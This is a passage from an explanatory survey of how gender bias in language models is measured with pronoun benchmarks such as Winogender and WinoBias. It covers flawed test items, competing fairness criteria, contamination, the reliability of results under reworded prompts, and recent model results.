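Reward models, which grade chatbots' answers, score complete texts, so a researcher can easily apply Winogender by comparing the scores of the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* did this with 24 models that have results on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety. RewardBench scores correlated strongly with accuracy on questions about safety and morality (0.80), but had almost no correlation with the size of a model's gender preference on Winogender (−0.09). With 24 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation in either direction.

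The direction of the preference also varied. Skywork-8B scored the feminine version higher in 64 of 240 pairs, and Eurus-RM-7B did so in 155. Of the 16 reward models compared earlier on Winogender and StereoSet, six leaned towards men on Winogender and four towards women.

These figures show a general preference for one gender, not stereotypes about jobs. A model that preferred "he" for every engineer and "she" for every nurse could still show no overall preference. That may partly explain why some models passed Winogender but not StereoSet.

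### What is the right answer when the text does not say?

Most Winogender and WinoBias sentences have an intended answer, which a model should give regardless of the pronoun's gender. Researchers disagree about sentences like the one in which either the doctor or the nurse could be late, and about blanks that either pronoun could fill. Some have argued that a model should treat men and women equally in these cases, others that it should match employment statistics, and others that it should answer "cannot tell".

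Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, showed that a developer can use instructions to choose whether a model's pronouns follow the gender makeup of jobs. They had Anthropic's models fill in the pronoun for the worker in Winogender sentences, and correlated the probability of a feminine pronoun with the share of women in each job. Without special instructions, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6. They then told the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, to avoid stereotypes and had it first write out how it would do so. The correlation fell to about 0, mostly because the model switched to "they". When they specified percentages for each job in the prompt, such as a 90% chance of a feminine pronoun, the correlation rose to nearly 1. Ganguli and colleagues say that which result is better depends on the context.

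Correlation is a crude measure because a model that gave "she" a probability of 49% for carpenters and 51% for nurses, with the other jobs in order between them, could have a correlation near 1 while treating the genders almost equally.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, measured the three ideals separately. They gave models Type 1 WinoBias sentences with three options: the two jobs and "unknown". For each job *x*, they calculated

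score(x) = share of "she" questions answered with x − share of "he" questions answered with x

They measure balance as the average absolute value of these scores, where 0 means equal treatment. They measure agreement with statistics as the slope of the scores plotted against the share of women in each job. The ideal slope is 2, because the score should rise from −1 to 1 as the share of women rises from 0 to 1.

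| Model | Balance (ideal 0) | "Unknown" answers | Slope (ideal 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.070 | 48.9% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.242 | 17.0% | −0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.422 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.574 | 0.1% | 2.10 |

Of the models in the study, GPT-4o mini was the furthest from equal treatment and the closest to the employment statistics. No model could meet both ideals, since equal treatment requires a slope of 0 and matching the statistics requires a nonzero slope.

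Ko and colleagues argue that answers that look biased may reflect the facts. But they treat all Type 1 sentences as having no right answer, although Zhao and colleagues wrote them to have one. A model that understood every sentence would choose the same person whether the pronoun was "he" or "she". It would have a slope of 0 and never answer "unknown", so it would fail two of the three criteria even though its answers were correct.

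The ideal slope is also questionable for sentences that really are ambiguous. In WinoBias's figures, women make up 52% of editors and 2% of carpenters. If a sentence mentions one of each and gives no other clue, the chance that "she" is the editor is 52 in 54, or 96%, and the chance that "he" is the editor is 48 in 146, or 33%. Someone guessing from these figures would therefore give "editor" a score of 0.63, the difference between the two chances. The ideal line gives 0.04 because it doesn't account for the other person's occupation.

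To support the statistical criterion, Ko and colleagues asked 58 people to pick the least objectionable of three responses: a mostly female job, a mostly male job, or "not sure". The participants chose "not sure" only about a quarter of the time, and their choices had a slope of 1.41. This suggests that people dislike evasive answers, but a guess about a particular person can still be wrong.

Kotek and colleagues object to using employment statistics as a target because today's figures partly result from barriers that kept women out of some jobs. Gadhia and colleagues likewise used the statistics only as a reference point. It is also unclear whether models follow them. For "he", models' choices in Kotek and colleagues' study correlated more closely with people's beliefs about jobs (0.67) than with employment statistics (0.50), though for "she" the two correlations were nearly equal (0.49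 and 0.46).

Gender bias in models can also be compared with human data. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had models rate the personality of a newly hired man or woman. In Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a gender difference in emotionality five times as large as the one in Koreans' descriptions of themselves. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the people were describing themselves, while the model was describing a stranger.

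"Cannot tell" seems the best answer when someone asks about a particular person and the text does not settle it, but it does not help a translator who has to choose a gendered word. Following the statistics would then produce the fewest errors. If 95% of secretaries are women, always guessing "woman" is wrong 5% of the time, but all of those errors are about men, and every male secretary is misidentified.

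### Test sentences in the training data

WinoBias is publicly available, and Kapoor and Narayanan think GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were probably trained on all of it. They infer this from OpenAI's reported use of public code repositories. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a related set of puzzles, describes how such exposure, known as contamination, inflates test results.

Contamination should narrow the gap on paired tests. A model that memorised the answers would get both halves of each pair right. A model that memorised only the sentences would have seen each one equally often with "he" and "she", so its probabilities for the two should move closer together. Contamination is therefore an unlikely cause of a gap, but it makes a pass less informative. Kapoor and Narayanan note that if they had found no bias, they could not have told whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or the models had memorised the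 test.

The usual remedy is to write new sentences, as Kotek and colleagues and *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) did. This works only until the new sentences enter a model's training data. Kotek and colleagues printed just one of the four versions of each sentence to slow this down, and Kapoor and Narayanan call for private test sets.

A model may also respond to the form of a test it has never seen. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models favoured "they" more and "he" less when the prompt made it obvious that the test was about gender. A model that passes such a test may behave differently when a user asks it to summarise a letter.

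### Models that favour women

Some recent models prefer feminine pronouns or treat women more favourably than men. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten open-weight models. Across twelve jobs from accountant to chef, OLMo-7B prefers "she" for all but carpenter. The 1B and 32B models of the same family prefer "he" for all twelve, while the 70B Llama model prefers "they" for all but cashier. The preference can also change with the number of worked examples in the prompt. In *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025), a 7B model gave mostly masculine answers on WinoBias sentences with two examples and mostly feminine ones with four.

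None of the pronoun studies in this section tested the leading commercial models of 2026. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested some models from that year on other tasks. They cite earlier studies that found a fairly consistent tendency to favour women, but their own results for ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 were much more mixed. They asked each model to imagine who had written childlike phrases about things like dolls and action figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 assigned "boyish" phrases to girls more often than "girlish" phrases to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse.

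The other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference between the two directions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 still gave heavily stereotyped answers about both boys and girls. They scored between 0.09 and 0.12 in both directions, on a scale where 0 means that every answer fits the stereotype and 1 means that every answer contradicts it.

Bolzoni and Capraro also asked the models whether it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 when the victim was a woman and 6.10 when the victim was a man. Llama 4 Scout answered 1 every time. A pronoun test would not detect this difference, which has nothing to do with jobs.

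WinoBias can also miss a general preference for women in a model's writing. Both people in its sentences have jobs, so a model that would write "she" for everyone would be no more likely to link "she" to one than to the other, and its gap would be zero. It would pass this test for stereotyping despite not treating men and women equally. A model can have both this preference and ordinary job stereotypes, as OLMo 3 did in its stories.

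A reversed gap means a model does better on anti-stereotypical sentences than on pro-stereotypical ones. A small reversed gap may be chance, like the one-sentence difference out of 120 in the *WinoGrande* result, but a large one is still gender bias because the model's answer depends on the pronoun. Qwen2 7B Instruct's slope of −0.86 means it tended to link "she" to mostly male jobs and "he" to mostly female ones. The base version of the model had a slope of almost exactly 0, so the reversal came from later training. Ko and colleagues suggest that this training overcorrected for bias, but they did not examine the training data.

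A reversed gap would also be harmful in ordinary text, where most people's jobs fit the stereotype. In BUG, the large collection of natural sentences, stereotypical sentences outnumber anti-stereotypical ones by about 1.8 to one. On text with that mixture, a reversed gap would cause about 1.8 times as many extra errors as an ordinary gap of the same size, and those errors would affect people such as female nurses and male carpenters.

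## Expert inspection of the test items and of how they define gender

To judge whether a set of test sentences is any good, somebody has to read them and ask what each one could reveal, because running a program on them shows only how it answers.

The answer depends on what the test is for, and researchers were often unclear about that. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Su Lin Blodgett and three co-authors surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language systems, 20 of them about coreference. Many gave vague or inconsistent reasons for studying bias and did not say whom it would harm or how. Their measurements often did not match their reasons either. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four measured it. A paper could cite women losing job interviews as a concern, then report a score on invented sentences without connecting the two. Blodgett and her co-authors advised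 researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what way and to whom.

### Reading the items one by one

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined the items in Winogender, WinoBias and two tests of stereotyped sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The title refers to a StereoSet item labelled as a test of racial stereotypes. The item begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon", and the model then has to choose between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and one about an exchange student who stars in the football team. Neither sentence is about salmon, and it is hard to see what the choice would reveal about race.

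Four of the five authors independently read items from all the tests, noted whatever looked wrong, and merged their notes into one list, which their paper condenses to 22 kinds of flaw. They asked whether each test's creators had settled on a clear construct and whether the items matched it. They did not impose their own definition of stereotyping, because researchers can reasonably choose different ones. They then checked random samples of 100 items from each test, and all 120 of Winogender's templates.

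| Test | Items with no flaw | Items with no flaw or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |
| WinoBias, Type 2 (grammar) | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, Type 1 (knowledge) | 22% | 28% |
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |

The middle column is strict because one flaw of any kind disqualifies an item. If each of the 22 flaws affected 5% of items, independently of the others, only 32% of items would have none. The WinoBias figures could therefore come from many fairly rare problems. They are also estimates, and a result of 22 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 15% to 31%. Even allowing for both points, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs do poorly, since hardly any of their items passed.

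### Slips and failures of concept

Some of the flaws are simple mistakes. In one WinoBias sentence, a tailor gives a farmer a sweater "and asked to put it on". The word "him" is missing, so the sentence has no pronoun to resolve.

The WinoBias answer key also contains errors. It links "his" in "The supervisor berated the accountant for his poor behavior" to the supervisor. Most readers would choose the accountant, because supervisors usually berate people for what those people have done. In a similar sentence, the supervisor berates the accountant for failing to follow "her" protocol. The key links "her" to the accountant, but the protocol is more likely the supervisor's.

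Blodgett and colleagues class mistakes like these as basic errors, which are fairly easy to repair. Repairing them alone would raise the share of flawless items only from 58% to 59% in Winogender, and from 22% to 28% in WinoBias's Type 1 sentences, because most of the flawed items have a conceptual problem.

In one such item, a labourer convinces a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger. The item is meant to test whether a program associates labourers with men, but it also invokes the stereotype that labourers are strong. When the pronoun is "she", the gender stereotype favours the clerk, while the strength stereotype favours the labourer, who is the right answer. A program could therefore pass because the strength stereotype outweighed the gender one.

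Winogender avoids some of these complications by pairing each job with a person who should have no gender association. But that person is not always neutral. Blodgett and colleagues give "homeowner" as an example. If a program associates homeowners with men, its answers reflect two gendered words, while the scoring rule is designed for only one.

The conceptual problems in the other two tests are more serious. One CrowS-Pairs item is about a bet on a Scottish or an American horse. One StereoSet item compares a caring mother with a mean one. A model does no harm by finding the caring mother more likely. The harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, and the item does not mention a father. Both tests also set the ideal score at 50%, where the model prefers the stereotyped version half the time. In slides for their paper, Blodgett and colleagues ask whether this accepts that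 a model will produce stereotypes fairly often.

These problems affect the evidence on pronoun tests, because researchers have used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs alongside them. Winogender and StereoSet results agreed only weakly on which of 16 reward models were biased. If at most 6% of StereoSet's items are sound, that weak agreement is poor evidence against Winogender.

### Equal weights and American jobs

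All four tests give every item the same weight, regardless of how much harm its stereotype could do. In WinoBias, an error about an editor lowers a program's score as much as an error about a carpenter, though women and men work as editors in almost equal numbers. Blodgett and colleagues find equal weighting worrying because so many items contain no meaningful stereotype. Unequal weights would require somebody to rank the harms, and people would disagree about the ranking. Rudinger and colleagues calculated separate results for each occupation in Winogender, which lets readers apply their own weights.

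Both pronoun tests use US employment statistics to classify jobs as typical for women or for men, but English-language programs learn from text written all over the world. Suppose women hold most jobs in an occupation in the United States but few in India. A program that learned from Indian newspapers might link "he" to that occupation, and WinoBias would count this stereotyped answer as anti-stereotypical. Blodgett and colleagues add that nobody had examined whether the tests capture stereotypes about people who belong to more than one group, such as Black women.

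### Do flawed items change the score?

Blodgett and colleagues read the items but did not run programs on them, so their percentages describe the tests, not the programs' scores. A test could contain many poor items and still rank programs correctly if the flaws affected every program in the same way.

The CrowS-Pairs creators have taken the criticism seriously, and warn on the project page that the benchmark may not be a good indicator of social bias. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) mentions a revised version from 2022, whose makers tried to fix the incorrect items. According to *BLOOM* (2022), a paper about a large multilingual model, Névéol and colleagues found no significant difference between language models' results on the original and revised versions. The flaws may have made little difference to the score, or the revision may have removed the slips but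 left the conceptual problems, in which case both versions may measure the wrong thing.

In pronoun tests such as WinoBias, the two versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun, so they share nearly all of their flaws. A shared flaw cannot by itself make a model's answer depend on "he" or "she". CrowS-Pairs lacks this protection. One of its items contrasts "He is Asian and nerdy" with "She is white and outgoing", which changes gender, race and personality at once.

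The sentence about the supervisor's "poor behavior" is an example. WinoBias lists supervisor as a mostly male occupation and accountant as a mostly female one. Here is how two imaginary programs would score with the original answer key and with a corrected one.

| Program's answers | Original key (supervisor) | Corrected key (accountant) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant for "his" and for "her" | Both wrong, no gap | Both right, no gap |
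| Supervisor for "his", accountant for "her" | Pro right, anti wrong | Pro right, anti wrong |

The wrong key lowers the first program's accuracy, but the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences is the same under both keys. The key also doesn't change the gap for any other program that always chooses one of the two people.

Other flaws can change the size of the gap. An ambiguous sentence gives a program few clues besides the stereotype, so it will tend to produce a larger gap than a clear sentence would. The labourer sentence probably produces a smaller gap. To learn which effect is stronger, researchers would have to score programs on the flawless items alone. Until then, a large gap is still good evidence that the pronoun affected the answers, but its exact size is less informative than it seems.

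The mix of items in a test also affects its results. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) used a framework from social psychology to balance the components of gender stereotypes in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and the correlation between the two tests improved significantly. Some of the difference between their results therefore came from covering different components, which is easier to fix than unclear items.

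Blodgett and colleagues hope to encourage testing, but they acknowledge that their criticism could discourage it and that many of the problems have no obvious solution. One of their suggestions is to involve people who have experienced language-related harms in deciding which groups and stereotypes a test should include.

### Pronouns and people

An item can be free of all 22 flaws and still depend on a questionable idea of gender. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Yang Trista Cao and Hal Daumé distinguish four concepts of gender that researchers often conflate.

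| Kind of gender | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | A class of nouns that other words have to agree with | German "die Tierärztin", a female vet |
| Referential | Wording that presents a particular person as female, male or neither | "She" for a colleague |
| Lexical | Part of a word's meaning, whether or not it refers to a real person | "Mother", "Mrs." |
| Social | The roles and traits that a society expects of women and men | Hearing that a cousin is a librarian and assuming the cousin is a woman |

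A person's own sense of gender is a separate issue. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere, and people who transition may change their pronouns permanently.

WinoBias changes referential gender, meaning the pronoun, and researchers interpret the result as a difference in how a program treats women and men. Pronouns usually match gender, so this is often a reasonable shortcut, but it leaves out some people whom a coreference program could harm. Cao and Daumé describe software that extracts work experience from CVs. If a candidate has transitioned and changed pronouns, a program that links each person to only one set of pronouns may miss some of the candidate's jobs. That would be an allocational harm, and no test with a single pronoun in each sentence could detect it.

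Cao and Daumé examined about 150 papers that mention gender and found that the shortcut was almost universal. Of the 18 coreference papers that dealt with social gender, only one distinguished it from gender in language, and 17 assumed that there are only two genders. Cao and Daumé found the same assumption in two of Daumé's earlier papers.

They also ran an experiment to find out which gender cues people use. They collected Wikipedia passages with one pronoun and two names, as in GAP, but did not require the two people to have the same gender. They then hid cues in four ways:

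- They replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns such as "they", "xey" or "ze".
- They replaced names with an initial and a random surname.
- They replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "sister" with "sibling".
- They deleted titles such as "Mrs."

Crowdworkers chose the antecedent in each version. Their accuracy fell significantly when the pronoun was neutral, and names were another important cue. Gendered nouns and titles had no significant effect, although only 3% of the passages contained a title. With a neutral pronoun, accuracy was essentially the same whether or not the other cues remained. Five coreference programs showed much the same pattern, with lower accuracy.

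Cao and Daumé conclude that gender-based inferences, especially social stereotypes, matter most in how people resolve pronouns. The results clearly show that people use gender, but the evidence about stereotypes is weaker. A reader who links "she" to Rebekah rather than Lyndon can do so sensibly from the names, without a stereotype about what women do. Some crowdworkers may also have found "xey" unfamiliar or read "they" as plural, which would lower accuracy for reasons other than stereotyping. The experiment does raise a problem for training data. Developers treat crowdworkers' answers as correct labels, so if the workers rely on gender to resolve pronouns, programs can learn to do the same.

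Cao and Daumé's collection of 95 real documents includes many people whom the usual tests leave out. It consists of Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. "They" makes up 35% of the pronouns, and neopronouns (newer sets such as "xe" and "xem") make up another 18%. The best program scored about 34 F1 on the collection. All the programs recognised at least 95% of the "he" and "she" forms as mentions. On average they recognised about 90% of the "they" forms and only 13% of the neopronouns, and two programs recognised no neopronouns at all.

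At these rates, the programs overlooked roughly one pronoun in five. This is a serious failure for people who use neopronouns, but it cannot explain most of the low score, because the programs' overall recall was below 30%. They must also have missed other mentions or linked them wrongly. The documents are difficult for several reasons, so the 34 F1 does not measure bias against non-binary people.

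### Repairing Winogender

In WinoPron, Gautam and colleagues repaired faulty Winogender items and added missing pronouns. The two sentences in a pair should be identical up to the pronoun, but in one original pair, the first begins "The counselor disclosed to the patient" and the second "The patient disclosed to the counselor". The correct answer in both is the person named first, so a program that always chooses the first person gets both right.

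Singular "they" caused another problem. It required a different verb in 17% of the templates ("he was", but "they were"), so a program's answer could change because of the verb.

The original templates also use pronoun forms very unevenly. The pronoun is a subject ("he") in 89 templates, a possessive ("his") in 27 and an object ("him") in only four. Winogender therefore provides almost no evidence about "him" and "her" as objects. The imbalance cannot directly favour one gender, because every template comes with every pronoun.

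WinoPron has 120 templates for each of three pronoun forms. Each template is used with "he", "she", "they" and the neopronoun "xe", which makes 1,440 sentences. Two of the authors agreed on every answer, and an independent annotator found a single correct answer in 98.2% of cases.

All nine models that Gautam and colleagues tested scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of 10 F1 points. The new test also covers harder material, so the drop does not show that faults in the old items had inflated scores by 10 points. The accuracy of the two best models, the largest versions of the language model FLAN-T5, varied considerably with the form of the pronoun.

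| Model | Subject ("he") | Possessive ("his") | Object ("him") |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-xl | 94.3% | 89.3% | 81.9% |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 96.3% | 90.0% | 78.6% |

With these accuracies, the xl model would average 92.8% on Winogender's mixture of forms and 88.5% on equal numbers of each form. The change of mixture would therefore account for about 4 of the 8.4 points that the xl model lost, and about 6 of the 8.7 points that the xxl model lost. The rest could come from the repairs, the new sentences, or both.

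Gautam and colleagues suggest that object pronouns are harder partly because they are rarer. "Him" appears about half as often as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text. Rarity may also explain some of the differences between sets of pronouns. Two dedicated coreference programs did well with "he" and "she", but were close to chance with "they" and far below it with "xe". The FLAN-T5 models showed no large difference between the four sets.

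### Separating bias from inability

A program can fail with "she" because it is biased or because it does not understand the sentence. WinoPron's scoring method tries to separate the two in three steps:

1. Keep only the pairs of templates where the program links each pronoun to one of the two people.
2. Of these, keep the pairs that the program resolves correctly with at least one set of pronouns, which suggests that it understands them.
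3. Look for failures on the same pairs with another set of pronouns.

Suppose a program resolves both sentences about an accountant and a taxpayer correctly when the pronoun is "he", but chooses the taxpayer both times when the pronoun is "she". Gautam and colleagues call this a negative bias between "she" and "accountant". If the program had chosen the accountant both times with "she", the bias would be positive.

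They applied the method to two sizes of SpanBERT. The smaller model was biased on a larger share of the pairs it could resolve, and both models had more negative than positive biases. Some results match familiar stereotypes. The larger model under-linked "she" to accountants and plumbers, and "he" to receptionists and secretaries.

Other results are hard to make sense of. The smaller model linked "them" to the manager too often and "their" too rarely. Gautam and colleagues compared lists of biased occupations by dividing the number of occupations on both lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. The two models' lists for "he" and "she" scored between 0.10 and 0.18. Within each model, the lists for different forms of the same pronoun overlapped about as little, scoring from 0 to 0.29.

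Gautam and colleagues take this as evidence that bias differs between "she" and "her". Much of the difference may be noise, because each occupation has only one pair of templates for each form. Two lists of ten occupations drawn at random from the 60 would share one or two and score about 0.09, close to many of the observed figures.

A program can also easily pass the check on ability by luck. One that tossed a coin for every sentence would get both sentences in a pair right a quarter of the time. With four sets of pronouns to try, it would get 68% of the pairs right with at least one set, and the method would then count many of its other failures as bias. The check works better for strong programs than for weak ones. SpanBERT-base resolved only 24.3% of the pairs correctly, just below the 25% expected from coin tossing, so its list of biases deserves particular caution.

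### When the noun already has a gender

German occupation nouns, unlike most English ones, usually indicate a person's gender. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin", so both the article and the noun show which pronoun should follow. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tests seven language models on German sentences. A typical item introduces a vet and gives the vet's pronoun. The model then has to fill in that pronoun again, sometimes after up to five sentences about somebody else. The test includes the gender-neutral noun forms "de Tierarzte" and "dier Tierarzt\*in", and two sets of neopronouns, "en" and "xier".

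When no introduction specified a pronoun, the models almost always chose "er" (he) for masculine nouns and "sie" (she) for feminine ones. They almost never chose a neopronoun for a neutral noun, though they could repeat one that the text had just used. They made many errors when the text included sentences about a second person, usually by repeating that person's pronoun.

| Pronoun set | Accuracy |
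|---|---|
| er | 66.5% |
| sie | 63.2% |
| xier | 66.7% |
| en | 23.5% |

The differences between "er", "sie" and "xier" were not statistically significant, whereas in similar English tests models did significantly better with "he" than with "she". Mewes and colleagues plausibly conclude that the extra gender marking in German reduces bias. But the German noun largely indicates the answer, so the model does not have to decide whether a vet is more likely to be a man or a woman. A model with strong stereotypes about vets could still follow the grammar. Equal accuracy on these items is therefore evidence of good grammatical agreement, but only weak evidence that the model has no stereotypes.

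When models did override the grammar, they showed little sign of a stable stereotype. They used the masculine object pronoun too often for hairdressers and the feminine one too often for stockbrokers, the opposite of what one might expect. No model's biases correlated significantly between forms of the same pronoun, much as in WinoPron. Mewes and colleagues did not test chat models, and they warn that artificial sentences and a forced choice between pronouns may give different results from ordinary writing.

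### Texts that leave gender open

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how models rewrite short messages and notes, rather than how models resolve pronouns in single sentences. One hundred English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote 640 texts, which average 66 words. Each text is about a person identified by name, job, title or family relationship, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the texts as journalism or to make them funnier.

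Misgendering here means changing a person's stated gender, and gendering means adding a gender that the text does not give. When a text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When a text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. In one rewrite, a social worker of unstated gender became "the nice lady". When the original noun did not suggest a gender, the models added "he" more often than "she".

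A test that always supplies "he" or "she", as WinoBias does, would miss this behaviour.

The models made fewer of these changes for occupations than for names, titles or family terms. Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have reduced bias for the occupations that dominate existing tests, and that the improvement has not spread to other words. Their scoring rule may explain part of the difference, because it counts any gendered pronoun that was not in the original text as an error, even when the text calls the person "Mrs. Thompson" or "the husband". Those words have lexical gender, in Cao and Daumé's terms, and many readers would accept "she" for Mrs. Thompson if the text gave no pronoun. But if the text uses "they" for Mrs. Thompson, the model has replaced a pronoun the writer chose. The comparison between occupations and names is more informative, since many names suggest a gender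 without determining it.

### How other benchmarks compare

Unclear definitions are also common outside research on gender. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

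The percentages are approximate because a single expert did the main coding for most papers, and two coders agreed moderately on a sample of 46 (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The review also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences.

The 2018 pronoun tests look better next to these figures than their flaws might suggest. Zhao and colleagues tested the significance of their gaps, Rudinger and colleagues checked that people could answer their sentences, and both groups warned that a good score does not prove that a program is unbiased. Both groups did less well on the first of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations, which is to define the phenomenon precisely and say which parts of it the test leaves out. They used the broad term "gender bias" for results that concern only stereotypes about jobs.

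## Repeating a test with changed wording

Researchers check whether a program's answers are stable by changing something that should not matter, such as a verb, an extra clause or the layout of a prompt, and running the test again. An expert can judge whether a test sentence is ambiguous by reading it, but not whether a different verb would change the program's answer. Psychologists call agreement between two versions of a test alternate-form reliability. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes high reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, a program that always chooses the worker would have a perfectly stable score that does not measure stereotyping.

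### The electrician and the homeowner

In one Winogender sentence, an electrician "warned the homeowner that she might need an extra day" to rewire a house. A coreference program built on SpanBERT linked "she" to one person and "he" to the other. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2023) changed "warned" to "cautioned", and the program then linked both pronouns to the same person.

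The bias may still be there in the second version, because the answer changes only if the pronoun pushes one candidate's score past the other's. Suppose that in the "warned" sentence the electrician leads the homeowner by 0.4 points with "he" and trails by 0.6 with "she". In the "cautioned" sentence, the electrician leads by 1.4 points with "he" and 0.4 with "she". Changing the pronoun shifts the gap between the scores by one point in both sentences, but it changes the answer only in the first.

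Selvam and colleagues made seven new versions of Winogender. In one, they replaced words with synonyms by hand in all 120 templates. In two others, they added a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" after the person with the job or after the other person. In the other four, they put an adjective before or after one of the two people. They ran all the versions on SpanBERT, Longformer (a model for long documents), and three sizes of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. The score is the percentage of "he" and "she" pairs in which the model's answer changed.

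| Program | Original | Synonyms | Clause after the job | Clause after the other person | Range over all eight versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 5.8 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 4.5–10.3 |
| UnifiedQA small | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 5.3–8.0 |
| Longformer | 9.2 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 6.9–12.1 |
| UnifiedQA large | 15.4 | 15.8 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 15.4–25.5 |
| UnifiedQA base | 16.7 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 13.8–17.9 |

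The same change could push two programs in opposite directions. A clause after the job lowered SpanBERT's score slightly but raised the large UnifiedQA model's by eight points. An adjective in that position raised the large model's score to 25.5%, the biggest change in any program's Winogender score. (The paper's text describes this as a reduction in bias, but its table of results has an increase.)

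Some programs also changed rank. SpanBERT tied for the lowest score on the original test but came third when a clause was added after the mention of the other person. The large and base UnifiedQA models swapped places in six of the seven new versions of the test.

Selvam and colleagues conclude that such tests are unreliable, but their table also contains evidence of stability. In every version, SpanBERT, Longformer and the small UnifiedQA model scored lower than the other two programs. The five programs' original scores correlate with their scores on each new version at 0.87 to 0.99, which would be respectable for a psychological test. The correlations are this high largely because the programs fall into two groups with very different scores. Winogender reliably separated these two groups, but it did not reliably separate the programs within each group.

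Using synonyms alone changed the scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points, or one to seven of the 240 pairs. If one treats the pairs as a random sample of possible sentences, a score of 5.8% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so shifts of this size are not surprising.

Some of the changes may also have been relevant to gender bias. The added adjectives included "beautiful", "gentle", "strong" and "aggressive", which carry gender stereotypes. One replacement meant to be a synonym changed flossing to avoid gum disease into brushing to avoid cavities. Selvam and colleagues accept that their replacements are not always exact, but argue that none should affect gender bias.

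They found larger effects on a second test, in which a program has to recognise that "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man bought a bagel". When they changed "bought" to "did not buy" in both sentences, one program's share of correct answers fell from 41.6% to 13.4% and another's rose from 15.3% to 20.0%, reversing their ranking. Some programs may treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, which is unrelated to gender.

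Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates for four language tasks and found that the changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% fall to a 162% rise. Percentages like these can exaggerate instability when the original score is small. For example, SpanBERT's score rose from 5.8 to 10.3, an increase of 77%, but the change affects fewer than one pair in twenty.

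### Separating wording from chance

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer after a rewording does not prove that the wording mattered. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) controlled for this in *BiAxisBias*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. Twenty of the statements were about gender alone, and the rest covered topics such as religion, age and combinations of gender with ethnicity. They worded the question in five ways, including "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?"

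Across the five versions, models gave more than one answer in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. On a smaller set, Gan and colleagues compared three different wordings with three repeats of an identical prompt. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical prompts, so about 60% of the apparent sensitivity to wording would have occurred without any change in wording. The remaining 4.2 points may not carry over to other models, because the confidence interval that allows for differences between the eight models includes zero (−0.5 to 9.0).

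Each model's overall score still varied by 5 to 14 points depending on the wording, but the ranking was steadier. Four of the five wordings put the models in nearly the same order as the average of all five, and the fifth reversed four of the 28 pairs of models. The pattern for Winogender was similar, with rewording mainly changing the order of programs whose scores were already close.

The same problem affects benchmarks that don't test for bias. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, on average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions when researchers paraphrased them.

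### A sentence about somebody else

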